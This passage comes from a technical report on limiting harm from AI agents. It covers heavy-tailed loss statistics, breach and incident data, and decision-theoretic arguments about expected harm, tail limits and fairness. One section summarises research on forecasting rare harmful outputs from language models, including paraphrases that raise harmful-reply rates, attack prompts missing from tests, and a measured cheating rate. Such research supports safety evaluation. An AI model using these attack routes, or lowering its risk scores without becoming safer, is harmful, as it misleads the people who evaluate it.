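which is a rising straight line. With a tail index of 1.5, losses above €1 million exceed it by an average of €2 million. With 1.1, they exceed it by an average of €10 million.

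The company's record of 1,000 incidents would contain only about six losses above €1 million. Their average excess would usually be far below €10 million, for the same reason that the overall average is usually too low. Even if the true mean is infinite, the plot shows a finite value at every threshold. A single huge loss can also make the line rise steeply along its whole length.

#### Hill estimator

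This check estimates the tail index directly from the $k$ largest losses. If $x_{(1)}$ is the largest loss, $x_{(2)}$ the next largest, and so on, the estimate is

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{k}{\ln\frac{x_{(1)}}{x_{(k+1)}} + \dots + \ln\frac{x_{(k)}}{x_{(k+1)}}}.$$

The tail index $\alpha$ can be estimated from the largest losses because the logarithm of the ratio of a Pareto loss to the threshold has an average of $1/\alpha$. Suppose the six largest losses are €8 million, €4 million, €2 million, €1.5 million, €1.2 million and €1 million. With the smallest of these as the threshold, the logarithms for the other five add up to 4.75, so the estimate of $\alpha$ is 5/4.75, or about 1.05. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.2, which includes values for which the mean is infinite and values for which both the mean and the variance are finite.

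The standard error of the estimated tail index $\alpha$ is about $\alpha/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of losses in the tail. If the true index is 1.1, the analyst needs about 330 losses in the tail to have a 50% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the index exceeds 1. If the tail is the largest tenth of losses, that requires about 3,300 incidents altogether. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) makes the general point that such estimators have an effective sample much smaller than the whole data set.

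Increasing $k$ reduces the random error but brings in ordinary losses that may not follow the power law, so the analyst should repeat the estimate for many values of $k$ and look for a range where it hardly changes. The Hill estimator also gives a tail index even when the losses have no power-law tail. With $k = 50$, it typically gives about 3.8 for 1,000 losses from an exponential distribution.

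#### Peaks over threshold

The last check doesn't assume a power law. For a wide range of distributions, Pickands, Balkema and de Haan proved that the excess over a high threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution, in which

$$P(\text{excess} > w) = \left(1+\frac{\xi w}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The analyst estimates the scale $\sigma$ and the shape $\xi$ from the losses above the threshold. A positive $\xi$ means a power-law tail with index $1/\xi$, zero means an exponential tail, and a negative $\xi$ means that losses have a maximum. The mean is finite only if $\xi$ is below 1, and the variance only if it is below 0.5.

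Allowing for all three shapes makes the estimate less precise. With 50 losses above the threshold and an estimate of 0.9, the 95% interval for $\xi$ runs from about 0.4 to 1.4, which corresponds to a tail index from 2.7 down to 0.7. Choosing the threshold raises the same difficulty as choosing $k$. Still, this is the best of the four checks for a requirement, because it can also provide evidence against a heavy tail.

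### Evidence from breaches, cyber losses and accidents

The best evidence about harms similar to the agent's comes from data breaches, usually measured by the number of personal records exposed. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (2015) fitted large breaches with Pareto distributions that had a maximum size. Every estimate of the tail index was below 1, so the mean would be infinite without the maximum. The tail index fell by about 0.027 a year, and the maximum was rising.

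*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found an even heavier tail for breaches caused by hacking. The tail index fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. With an index of 0.35, a tenfold increase in the assumed maximum multiplies the average by about 4.5. However, the largest breaches were smaller than a pure power law would predict, and a lognormal tail fitted as well as a Pareto tail with a maximum. The evidence that a few breaches expose most of the records is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular tail index. Harm also doesn't necessarily increase in proportion to the number of records exposed.

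Losses measured in money seem to have somewhat lighter tails. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) analysed 60,985 cyber complaints and reported a "tail index" of 0.81. That number is $\xi$, the inverse of what this report calls the tail index, which is therefore about 1.24. Someone who confused the two would wrongly conclude that the mean was infinite. The value for the 53,260 complaints about fraud was about the same. If all losses followed a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.24, the worst 1% would account for about 41% of the total.

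Taleb and Cirillo report that operational losses, which come from failed processes, systems or staff, often appear to have a tail so heavy that even the mean is infinite. They give no tail index for these losses, and they expect a firm's capitalization to limit the losses.

Accident losses can also have a heavier tail than engineers forecast. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) divided nuclear incidents from 1957 to 2011 into five periods with 25 incidents each. In all five, the tail index for losses above $30 million was around 0.7, which implies an infinite mean unless losses have a maximum. Safety analyses of nuclear plants had also predicted a heavy tail, but with a finite mean and variance. A tail index estimated from so few incidents is uncertain, but finding similar values in five separate periods makes it more believable.

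Some analysts estimate how often events larger than any on record will occur. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) resampled a set of cyber losses 10,000 times, fitted a power law to each sample, and then estimated how often events up to 1,000 times as large as the largest in the data would occur. The largest was MOVEit, a mass theft of data in 2023 through a flaw in a file-transfer program. Resampling shows how much the forecast depends on which events happen to be in the data, but it can't show whether the power law holds for larger events.

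Few of these losses involved machine learning. They are still relevant to an agent that manages customer accounts, because the size of a breach depends largely on how many records are accessible, whether a person or a program makes the mistake. They have little relevance to a model that reads scans one at a time.

### The size of AI incidents

Public records of AI incidents have grown quickly but rarely include the size of the loss. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) studies 1,498 incidents from MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which rates each incident from 0 to 5 for ten types of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and only 10 are rated 5.

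These ratings rank incidents but don't measure how much worse one is than another. Suppose a rating of 1 meant a loss of €10,000. If a rating of 5 meant €1 million, the ten worst incidents would cost €10 million, a little less than the €11.7 million for the 1,166 mildest. If a rating of 5 meant €1 billion, the ten worst would cost €10 billion, and the mildest would add almost nothing to the total. The ratings are consistent with both scales, so nobody can estimate a tail index from them. The tracker also uses language models to classify incidents, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

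Giudici and colleagues calculate measures of "concentration", which describe how unevenly incidents are spread over the five positive ratings. These measures are not evidence of a heavy tail, because they don't show how much of the harm comes from the worst incidents. For example, environmental harm has the highest concentration of the ten types, but direct environmental harm scores lowest on their separate measure of severity.

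Other sources also report that data on the size of losses are scarce. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that public incident databases "rarely if ever include exact dollar costs". It predicts that insurers will use private data and the costs of similar incidents that didn't involve AI. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) bases its loss sizes on scenarios because insurers don't yet have systematic records of claims involving agents. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), public databases give only a lower bound on total harm because they omit unreported incidents.

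Too few AI incidents have known losses to fit a tail. The AI Incident Database, which supplies data to the MIT tracker, added 148 incidents between May and July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). At that rate, it would take more than five years to collect the 330 tail losses needed to distinguish a tail index of 1.1 from 1, even if every report gave the amount lost and the largest tenth of losses counted as the tail.

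*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests limiting the tail by testing. If an agent never leaks sensitive data or makes an unauthorised payment despite sustained attacks by testers, its worst possible losses are smaller. Such tests are useful evidence, but they can miss attacks that nobody thought of. A limit on payments that the bank enforces and the agent can't change is a better reason to assume a maximum loss.

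### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

It is much easier to measure how often a language model misbehaves than how much damage results. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that underlies the peaks-over-threshold method, to forecast behaviour too rare to appear in a test.

Jones and colleagues start with the probability $p$ that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour, which can be measured even if the model has never misbehaved in a test. They convert each query's $p$ to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and take the ten highest scores in the test. Plotted against the logarithm of their rarity, these scores often lie close to a straight line, which Jones and colleagues extend to rarer queries.

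Suppose that the worst query in 100 has a probability $p$ of 1 in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Then $-\ln p$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The method assumes that it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that close and 34% were too low. A simpler method based on a lognormal distribution gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. They assumed that queries in deployment would come from the same distribution as the test queries,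 and never forecast for more than a thousand times as many.

#### Later tests

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, got worse results from the same method. They used real prompts marked as toxic in a public data set, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. Their forecasts were too low for all eleven models.

They explain that the method fails if the line bends beyond the test data, or if the test lacks a rare kind of query that appears in deployment. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the attacks are missing from the test, they don't affect its scores, so no way of drawing the line can correct for them.

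Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the models so that the forecasts would be more accurate. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared error by factors of 14 and about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. They warn that such training could lower a model's risk score without making it safer, so developers should also check the model with measurements that the training didn't use.

Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model can give the same information in many different words. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues instead estimated the probability of any harmful reply, using importance sampling with a version of the model that they had altered to misbehave more often. Their estimates from 30% of 7,725 queries gave a good approximation of the worst-case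 risk on the other 70%. This supports extrapolating to about 2.3 times as many queries as were used for the estimates, but a real deployment would require extrapolating much further.

They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can greatly raise the probability of a harmful reply. For one request about spreading xenophobia, a paraphrase raised that probability from about 1 in a million to 19% for the model Phi-4. A test that uses only one wording of each request could therefore miss the most dangerous queries.

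In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took the more direct approach of having new models answer messages from earlier users and counting the misbehaviour. Their analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations, and the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 for a type of cheating that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000. For that model, the method was no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same, though it did better for behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

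#### Rare behaviour and large harm

All of these methods forecast how often a model misbehaves, but rare behaviour isn't necessarily very harmful. An offensive word at the start of a reply may be extremely rare and do almost no damage, and an agent's mistakes may be common and occasionally ruinous. A probability also can't exceed 1, so even a perfect forecast of it can't show whether losses are heavy-tailed.

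Suppose a forecast correctly predicts that the company's agent will cause 100 incidents a year, each costing at least €10,000. With a tail index of 1.5, the expected harm is €3 million a year, within the limit of €8 million. With an index of 1.1, it is €11 million. With an index of 0.8, it is €46 million if no incident can cost more than €1 billion, and about €120 million if the maximum is €100 billion. Until there are enough recorded losses to narrow this range, the company should report all four figures and the assumption behind each.

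## Deciding whether average harm is the right thing to limit

When a few rare incidents carry most of the harm, the average is hard to estimate. But even someone who knew the average exactly would still have to decide whether to limit it or something else. Suppose a city of a million people is choosing between two ambulance dispatch systems. System A causes 10 deaths every year through delays. System B causes 9 deaths in a year with probability 0.999. With probability 0.001 it collapses during an emergency, and the year's total is 1,009. Its expected harm is

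$$0.999 \times 9 + 0.001 \times 1009 = 10 \text{ deaths per year,}$$

the same as A's. Both systems meet a limit of 10 and both fail a limit of 9.5, so an expected-harm requirement can't distinguish between them.

### The case for the average

If a person's death is just as bad whether nine or a thousand others die in the same year, then the harm in a year is proportional to the number of deaths. This doesn't settle how to compare a small chance of many deaths with the certainty of a few, so the case for limiting average harm needs a further argument.

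One way to complete the argument is to consider each resident's risk. If everyone in the city is equally likely to be among the dead, each resident's risk is 10 in a million per year with either system. Now suppose engineers improve B so that it causes 8 deaths in an ordinary year and 1,008 in a disaster. Its average falls to 9 deaths a year, and each resident's risk falls to 9 in a million. A city that still chose A to avoid the disaster would be choosing the system more likely to kill each resident.

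The economist John Harsanyi used similar reasoning about whole societies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagined people choosing a social order without knowing their own place in it. If a fifth of the population will be migrant workers, each person assumes a 20% chance of becoming one. Harsanyi argued that they would choose the order with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The argument is strong when people face equal risks and care only about their own survival. But a resident who also wants family and neighbours to survive might prefer A, because B's deaths can happen all at once.

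The other way to complete the case is to appeal to the long run. Over 1,000 independent system-years, B's expected total is 10,000 deaths, with a standard deviation of about 10% of that. Over 100,000 system-years, the standard deviation is only 1% of the expected total, and the difference between A and B almost disappears.

Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* identifies a gap in the simple version of this argument. In one example, 1,000 people have a deadly disease. A risky response has a 50% chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody, while a safe response saves exactly 400. Over 100 independent outbreaks, the risky response has less than a 3% chance of saving fewer people in total than the safe one. But a risk-averse person gives extra weight to bad outcomes, so they may still prefer the safe response even when a worse total is this unlikely.

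Zhao's own argument relies on a mathematical result about long series of gambles. The expected total grows in proportion to the number of gambles, but the total's standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. If the series is long enough, everyone except the extraordinarily risk-averse will therefore prefer to take the option with the higher expected value every time. Zhao adds that the decisions don't have to be identical, because each one belongs to a longer series that a person, or people in general, will face.

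This argument gives a reason to choose the improved B over A, but no reason to choose between A and the original B, whose averages are equal. The series may need to be long, because the improved B has a 9.5% chance of causing more deaths than A over 100 independent system-years, 8% over 1,000 and about 0.2% over 10,000. A thousand cities that each ran the improved B for ten years could therefore be confident of having fewer deaths in total than if they ran A.

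Zhao's argument requires independent failures, so it doesn't apply if the thousand cities all run software with the same fault. Zhao also excludes any series of decisions in which one has such high stakes that it outweighs all the others. A decision that risks 1,008 deaths probably outweighs a city's other safety decisions if each of those affects a handful of lives.

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) argues that the right attitude to risk depends on who is deciding. In one of her cases, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three. A human coordinator facing this choice once could reasonably take the certain rescue. But if a designer programs 100 such choices, always taking the gamble has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer people than always taking the certain rescue.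 Thoma therefore considers it unreasonable for the designer to choose the certain rescue every time. By the same reasoning, a regulator responsible for thousands of small, independent systems has good reason to limit average harm, but a city buying one dispatch system may have other priorities.

### When the long run never comes

Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that arguments from the law of large numbers may not fully apply to safety, because some systems are used only a few times. A city that runs B for ten years has a 99% chance of 90 deaths, ten fewer than with A, and a 1% chance of at least 1,090. B leads to one fewer death than A in an ordinary year and 999 more in a disaster year. It would take 999 ordinary years to make up for one disaster, and no dispatch system will run that long.

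Beninson and Lindell, in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, describe a more extreme case from a German study of reactor safety. The study put the chance of a certain accident at 1 in 2 billion per year for 25 reactors. The accident would expose the population to at least 420 million man-rem, a unit of radiation dose summed over everyone exposed. The expected dose is 0.2 man-rem per year, but the standard deviation is about 10,000. Beninson and Lindell point out that the expected dose will never occur, because the real dose will be either zero or enormous. They consider such an average too uncertain to be useful for comparisons. They think the average has great practical value for common events such as traffic accidents, because authorities can use it to plan hospital resources.

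That the average never occurs is a weak objection by itself. Nobody rolls 3.5 with a die, but 3.5 is still the right figure for predicting the total of a thousand rolls. The better objection is that the reactors will never run long enough to bring their total close to what the average predicts.

Some harms also prevent later benefits. If B's collapse destroyed the city, there would be no ordinary years afterwards in which to save lives. A defender of the average can include these later losses in the expected harm. If the collapse led to 500 further deaths in the following years, B's expected harm would rise to 10.5 and the city should choose A. This accounts for consequences that can be counted as deaths, but many people would consider the end of a community worse than the sum of the deaths. Beninson and Lindell suggest that people may refuse a very large harm of a new kind, however improbable,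 yet accept a new source of a harm that already threatens them.

A city that will use one system for ten years can therefore reasonably choose A, even though the averages are equal. It could also reasonably choose B, since B will very probably save ten lives.

### Risk as a curve

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define the risk of a course of action by the answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form a list of scenarios, each with a probability and an amount of harm. They reject the idea that risk is an average. Sorting the list by harm and adding up the probabilities, starting from the worst scenario, gives an exceedance curve, which shows the probability of reaching each level of harm.

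| Deaths in a year | Probability with A | Probability with B |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 1 | 1 |
| 10 or more | 1 | 0.001 |
| 11 or more | 0 | 0.001 |
| 1,009 or more | 0 | 0.001 |
| 1,010 or more | 0 | 0 |

The area under each curve is the expected harm. For A it is $10 \times 1 = 10$, and for B it is $9 \times 1 + 1000 \times 0.001 = 10$. Kaplan and Garrick say the risk is the whole curve, not its mean. They find "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent small accident, and they prefer "probability and consequence".

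They think one curve is not enough when people are unsure of the frequencies, so they would draw a family of curves and show how probable each one is. If B's yearly chance of disaster were equally likely to be 0.0005 or 0.0015, B would have two curves, with averages of 9.5 and 10.5 deaths. They also add an "other" category for accidents nobody has thought of, and estimate its frequency from the fact that none has happened yet.

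This is convincing advice on describing risk. A report that gave only "10 deaths per year" for both systems would leave out the fact most likely to change the city's mind. But to choose a system, the city has to rank the two curves. Sometimes the ranking is obvious. For example, a third system that caused exactly 9 deaths every year would be at least as good as A and B at every level of harm. The curves for A and B cross, however, because A is more likely to cause at least 10 deaths and B is more likely to cause at least 11.

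Kaplan and Garrick accept that a decision-maker could reduce each curve to a single number, but warn that this loses a lot of information. They wonder whether it would be better to show people the curves and ask if the preferred design is worth its extra cost. They also insist that a risk can be acceptable only as part of an option, considered along with that option's costs and benefits.

A city council that meets once to choose a system can look at the curves and decide. But an inspector who has to pass or fail systems needs a rule written in advance, and that rule has to treat some curves as better than others. Kaplan and Garrick's argument shows that A and B carry different risks, but that difference alone isn't a reason for the council to prefer one of them.

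### Expected utility and expected deaths

The standard theory of rational choice ranks options by their expected utility. People often assume that this means minimising expected deaths, but the two are the same only if every additional death reduces utility by the same amount. Suppose instead that the badness of $x$ deaths is $x^{1.5}$. The expected badness of each system is then

$$\text{A: } 10^{1.5} \approx 31.6, \qquad \text{B: } 0.999 \times 9^{1.5} + 0.001 \times 1009^{1.5} \approx 59.0,$$

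so A is much better. Beninson and Lindell report that most authors favour giving large consequences extra weight at very low probabilities, for example by raising the consequence to a power greater than 1. The choice of power matters a great deal:

| Power | Score for A | Score for B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.16 | 3.03 | B |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Equal |
| 1.1 | 12.6 | 13.2 | A |
| 1.5 | 31.6 | 59.0 | A |
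| 2 | 100 | 1,099 | A |

Expected utility theory doesn't determine the power. Zhao explains that in the orthodox theory a utility function only represents someone's preferences, which must satisfy conditions such as transitivity (whoever prefers X to Y and Y to Z must prefer X to Z). Utility in this sense does not measure moral value. A city that prefers A and a city that prefers B can therefore both be maximising expected utility.

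Thoma points out that designers of artificial agents usually understand utility in a more demanding way, as a measure of how far the agent achieves its goals. If the goal is to save lives and all lives count equally, utility has to be proportional to the number of lives, and the agent has to treat A and B alike. The encyclopedia entry adds that someone who ranks risks by expected deaths may not prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death to a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty, because the expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005. If the number of deaths is raised to the power of 1.5 before being multiplied by the probability, the scores are 0.001 and about 0.0035, so the preference becomes permissible.

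However, that power makes the 1,009th death in a year count about ten times as much as the 10th, which would be hard to justify to the 10th person's family. The extra weight is easier to defend if it represents additional losses, such as hospitals too full to treat other patients, but the city could then count those losses directly.

The result also depends on how the city groups the deaths. B is 87% worse than A when the city scores each year separately, but only 21% worse when it scores the total for ten years. Expected deaths don't have this problem, because they add up to the same total however the city groups them. Finally, the improved B scores 54.6 for a single year, so a city that used this power would choose A instead and leave every resident at greater risk.

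Expected utility theory thus permits the city to choose A. Whether this is a good choice depends on the city's reason for its utility function, and simply disliking large numbers doesn't seem to be a sound one.

### Giving bad outcomes more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak offers a way to be cautious while counting every death equally. In her theory, which Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, summarises, a person's attitude to risk is separate from both utilities and probabilities. List the outcomes from worst to best, with utilities $u_1$ to $u_n$, and let $p_i$ be the probability of an outcome at least as good as number $i$. The value of the option is

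$$u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r(p_i)\,(u_i - u_{i-1}).$$

The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function $r$ of the probability of getting it. If $r(p) = p$, the result is ordinary expected utility. If $r(p) = p^2$, uncertain improvements count for less, and Buchak calls the person risk-avoidant. In her example, a job at a risky start-up has an expected utility of 4.01 and a dull but stable job has 4. With $r(p) = p^2$, the start-up falls to 3.10 and the stable job stays at 4.

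If each death has a utility of −1, system A has a value of −10. System B has −1,009 at worst, with a 0.999 chance of an outcome that is better by 1,000:

$$-1009 + 0.999^2 \times 1000 \approx -11.$$

A city with this attitude would consider B as bad as 11 certain deaths and choose A. It treats the disaster as if it were about twice as likely as it is, but gives every death equal weight.

The main objection is that such preferences can be inconsistent. In a review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, Briggs (2015) traces this objection to the sure-thing principle, under which a result that two options share in some event should not affect the choice between them. The best-known challenge to the principle is the Allais paradox, shown here with deaths instead of prizes. The last column gives the number of certain deaths that a city with $r(p) = p^2$ would consider equally bad.

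| Plan | Deaths in event 1 (89%) | Deaths in event 2 (10%) | Deaths in event 3 (1%) | Expected deaths | Equivalent certain deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50.0 |
| Q | 50 | 0 | 100 | 45.5 | 50.5 |
| R | 100 | 50 | 50 | 94.5 | 99.4 |
| S | 100 | 0 | 100 | 90 | 99.0 |

The city prefers P to Q but S to R. Yet R and S differ from P and Q only in event 1, in which 50 people die under either P or Q and 100 die under either R or S. Buchak answers that a cautious person may care about a gamble as a whole. Plan P rules out anything worse than 50 deaths, whereas R and S will both very probably cause 100.

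The objection is more serious when information arrives in stages. Suppose the city chooses P and then learns that event 1 won't happen. P still means 50 deaths, but Q now has a 10 in 11 chance of no deaths and a 1 in 11 chance of 100, which the city considers equivalent to about 17 certain deaths. It will want to switch to Q. If it foresees this, it may pay to avoid finding out whether event 1 will happen. According to Briggs, Buchak replies that a person can either stick to a plan made in advance or take later changes of mind into account, and that someone who takes them into account may pay to avoid information. Buchak denies that this is irrational, because learning the facts and then keeping P was never really an option for a person who would switch.

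Giving something up to avoid information would be a bad policy for a safety regulator, whose work depends on looking for faults. A binding requirement is one way to commit to a plan, so it avoids this problem as long as the regulator doesn't rewrite it whenever new information arrives.

Other critics doubt how much the theory changes. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that for people who judge long courses of action, the theory recommends roughly the same choices as expected utility theory. With $r(p) = p^2$, caution adds 10% to B's expected deaths for a single year, but less than 2% to the expected total over 10,000 independent system-years. Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. If he is right, the city doesn't need a new theory to justify choosing A.

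Buchak has also used this kind of weighting to argue that societies should give more weight to the interests of the worse off. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) objects that her argument leads to choices that go against everyone's preferences. The improved B raises a similar difficulty. With $r(p) = p^3$, the city would treat the improved B as equivalent to 11 certain deaths and choose A, even though each resident would be safer with the improved B.

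A cautious city can use Buchak's theory to defend choosing A, though that defense is disputed. The theory doesn't show that a less cautious city would be mistaken to choose B, because it also allows $r(p) = p$.

### Who bears the risk and who agreed to it

So far the city has considered only how many people might die and how likely that is. Hansson objects that this leaves out who bears the risk, who benefits from it and who agreed to it. He compares throwing a brick down on someone from a high building with throwing it down without checking whether anyone is below. He doubts that a calculation with probabilities can express the moral difference between the two acts.

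Minimising expected deaths can also be unfair. Suppose someone must choose between exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of death and exposing each of 100 people to a probability of 0.01. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so minimising them means exposing the one person, who will very probably die.

Suppose all of A's deaths occur in an outlying district of 500 people, who wait longer for ambulances, without having been asked, so that the rest of the city gets them sooner. Each resident has a 2% chance of dying every year, while B would spread its deaths evenly over the city. The averages are still equal, but the district has a strong complaint against A. If B's deaths fell on the district instead, the complaint would be against B. Hansson's objection therefore shows that the city can't choose fairly from the death figures alone, but it gives no reason to prefer either system until the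 city knows who would die.

Hansson suggests that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that other considerations can override this right. An absolute right would make social life impossible, because any resident could veto anyone else's driving. He would allow a risk if it is part of a fair system of exchange that benefits the person exposed. For example, drivers endanger one another but also gain the freedom to drive.

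A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, can reply that the city should count more kinds of harm. Imposing a risk without consent causes fear, resentment and loss of trust, and the unfairness itself could count as a harm. Hansson accepts that one can define outcomes widely enough to include violated rights. But he argues that this still misses what is wrong with imposing a risk, because the wrong isn't a feature of any one outcome. A resident of the district who survives the year has still had to live with a 2% chance of death for other people's benefit. The consequentialist could count that exposure as a harm too, but the requirement would then no longer limit deaths alone, and someone would have to justify the weight given to each added harm.

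A more practical reply is that minimising expected deaths may be the fair exchange that Hansson wants. If a city makes many decisions this way and the burden falls on different people each time, almost everyone ends up safer. This reply is persuasive as long as the burden moves around, but it fails for the outlying district if the same 500 people lose every time.

Separate limits for groups or individuals can prevent the worst concentrations of risk, but no limit on deaths can show whether people agreed to the risk. To find out, the city would have to tell them about the 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster as well as the average harm, and ask whether they agree before it buys the system.

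## Adding limits on rare and severe outcomes

A limit of 10 expected deaths a year allows systems that can cause rare disasters. A system that killed 1,000 people in one year out of 100 and nobody in the other years would just meet it. Ambulance system B also meets it, despite a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,009 deaths. A city that prefers system A, which causes 10 deaths every year, can keep the limit on expected deaths and add a second limit that B fails. It has to choose the second limit carefully, because one common type would favour B.

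### Quantiles, tail averages and chance limits

The 99% quantile of yearly deaths is the smallest number that deaths don't exceed in at least 99% of years. Banks call it value at risk. It is 10 for A and 9 for B, so B would meet a limit of 9.5 but A would not. B's collapse is too rare to affect this quantile, which would still be 9 if the collapse killed everyone in the city. B's 99.95% quantile is 1,009, but the city would already have to know roughly how rare the disaster is to choose that level.

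Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids this problem by averaging over a stated worst fraction of outcomes. If $X$ is the harm and $q$ the fraction, then

$$\text{CVaR}_q(X) = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(X-t,\,0)]}{q} \right\}.$$

The minimum occurs when $t$ is the quantile at which the worst fraction begins. For B and the worst 1% of years, that quantile is 9 deaths. Deaths exceed 9 by 1,000 with probability 0.001, so B's CVaR is $9 + (0.001 \times 1000)/0.01 = 109$. A's CVaR is 10.

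| Worst fraction of years | CVaR for A | CVaR for B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the ordinary average) | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 10 | 19 |
| 1% | 10 | 109 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,009 |

A limit of 50 on the CVaR of the worst 1% would therefore rule out B. A limit of 1,000 would add nothing to the limit of 10 expected deaths. Harm is never negative, so the average of the worst 1% can be at most 100 times the overall average, which keeps it at or below 1,000 when the overall average is at most 10.

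The city could instead limit the probability of a disaster. For example, it could require that the probability of more than 100 deaths in a year be at most 0.0001. A would pass, and B would fail because its probability is 10 times the limit. Engineers call this a chance constraint, and it is the easiest of these rules to explain to residents. However, it treats 101 deaths and 100,000 deaths alike.

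The limit on the average partly makes up for that. If B's developer reduced the chance of a collapse to 0.0001, B would pass the chance constraint. B's usual 9 deaths a year would leave room for only one more expected death under the limit on the average, so B could meet both limits only if a collapse killed no more than about 10,000 people. With the chance constraint alone, B would pass even if a collapse killed the whole city of a million.

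### Limits for accidents of every size

A single threshold of 100 deaths does nothing about accidents that kill 50 people. To cover every size, the city can draw a line above which the exceedance curve must not rise. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter in an online engineering textbook, gives the usual form:

$$P(\text{$n$ or more deaths in a year}) \le \frac{C}{n^a}.$$

The constant $C$ sets the height of the line, and $a$ sets its steepness. Suppose the city limits the yearly probability of accidents with 10 or more deaths to 0.01. The limit for accidents with 1,000 or more deaths is then 0.0001 if $a = 1$ and 0.000001 if $a = 2$.

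Such lines normally apply to single accidents. A's deaths happen one at a time, when ambulances arrive late, so A passes if the line starts at 10 deaths. B fails because its collapse kills 1,000 people in one emergency with probability 0.001, which is 10 times the probability the line allows when $a = 1$ and 1,000 times when $a = 2$. If the city applied the line to yearly totals, A would fail too, because it is certain to cause 10 deaths. The requirement therefore has to specify whether the line applies to single accidents or yearly totals.

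#### British and Dutch lines

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses a single point as its criterion: an accident that kills 50 or more people once in 5,000 years. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, draws a line through that point with $a = 1$, which gives $C = 0.01$. The Dutch line for industrial installations is steeper, with $a = 2$ and $C = 0.001$, according to TU Delft.

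| Deaths in one accident | British line | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 10 million per year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 per year | 1 in 1 billion per year |

Neither line is an absolute limit. Dutch authorities must justify accepting a site's risk whether it is above or below their line. The British guidance told inspectors not to enforce reductions where the only concern was the number of people an accident could kill, rather than the risk to each individual. *Tolerable or Acceptable* (2005), a comparison of the two countries, warns that the same number can mean different things in each because their legal and historical contexts differ. US guidelines for dams use a line on which the expected yearly loss of life stays constant, which corresponds to $a = 1$, according to *Upper Bounds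 on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that collects limits from many fields.

#### Where the steeper slope comes from

TU Delft attributes the steeper slope partly to the public's aversion to large accidents. It also shows how such a line can follow from a national rule. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed a limit on the sum of the expected number of deaths per year and three times the standard deviation. A would score 10 under this rule, because its number of deaths never varies. B has a standard deviation of about 31.6, so it would score about 105.

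Now suppose the country has 1,000 independent chemical sites, each with a yearly probability $p$ of an accident that kills $n$ people. The standard deviation of the national total is about $n\sqrt{1000p}$. The expected number of deaths is small by comparison, so with a national limit of 3 the rule becomes

$$3n\sqrt{1000p} \le 3, \quad\text{so}\quad p \le \frac{0.001}{n^2}.$$

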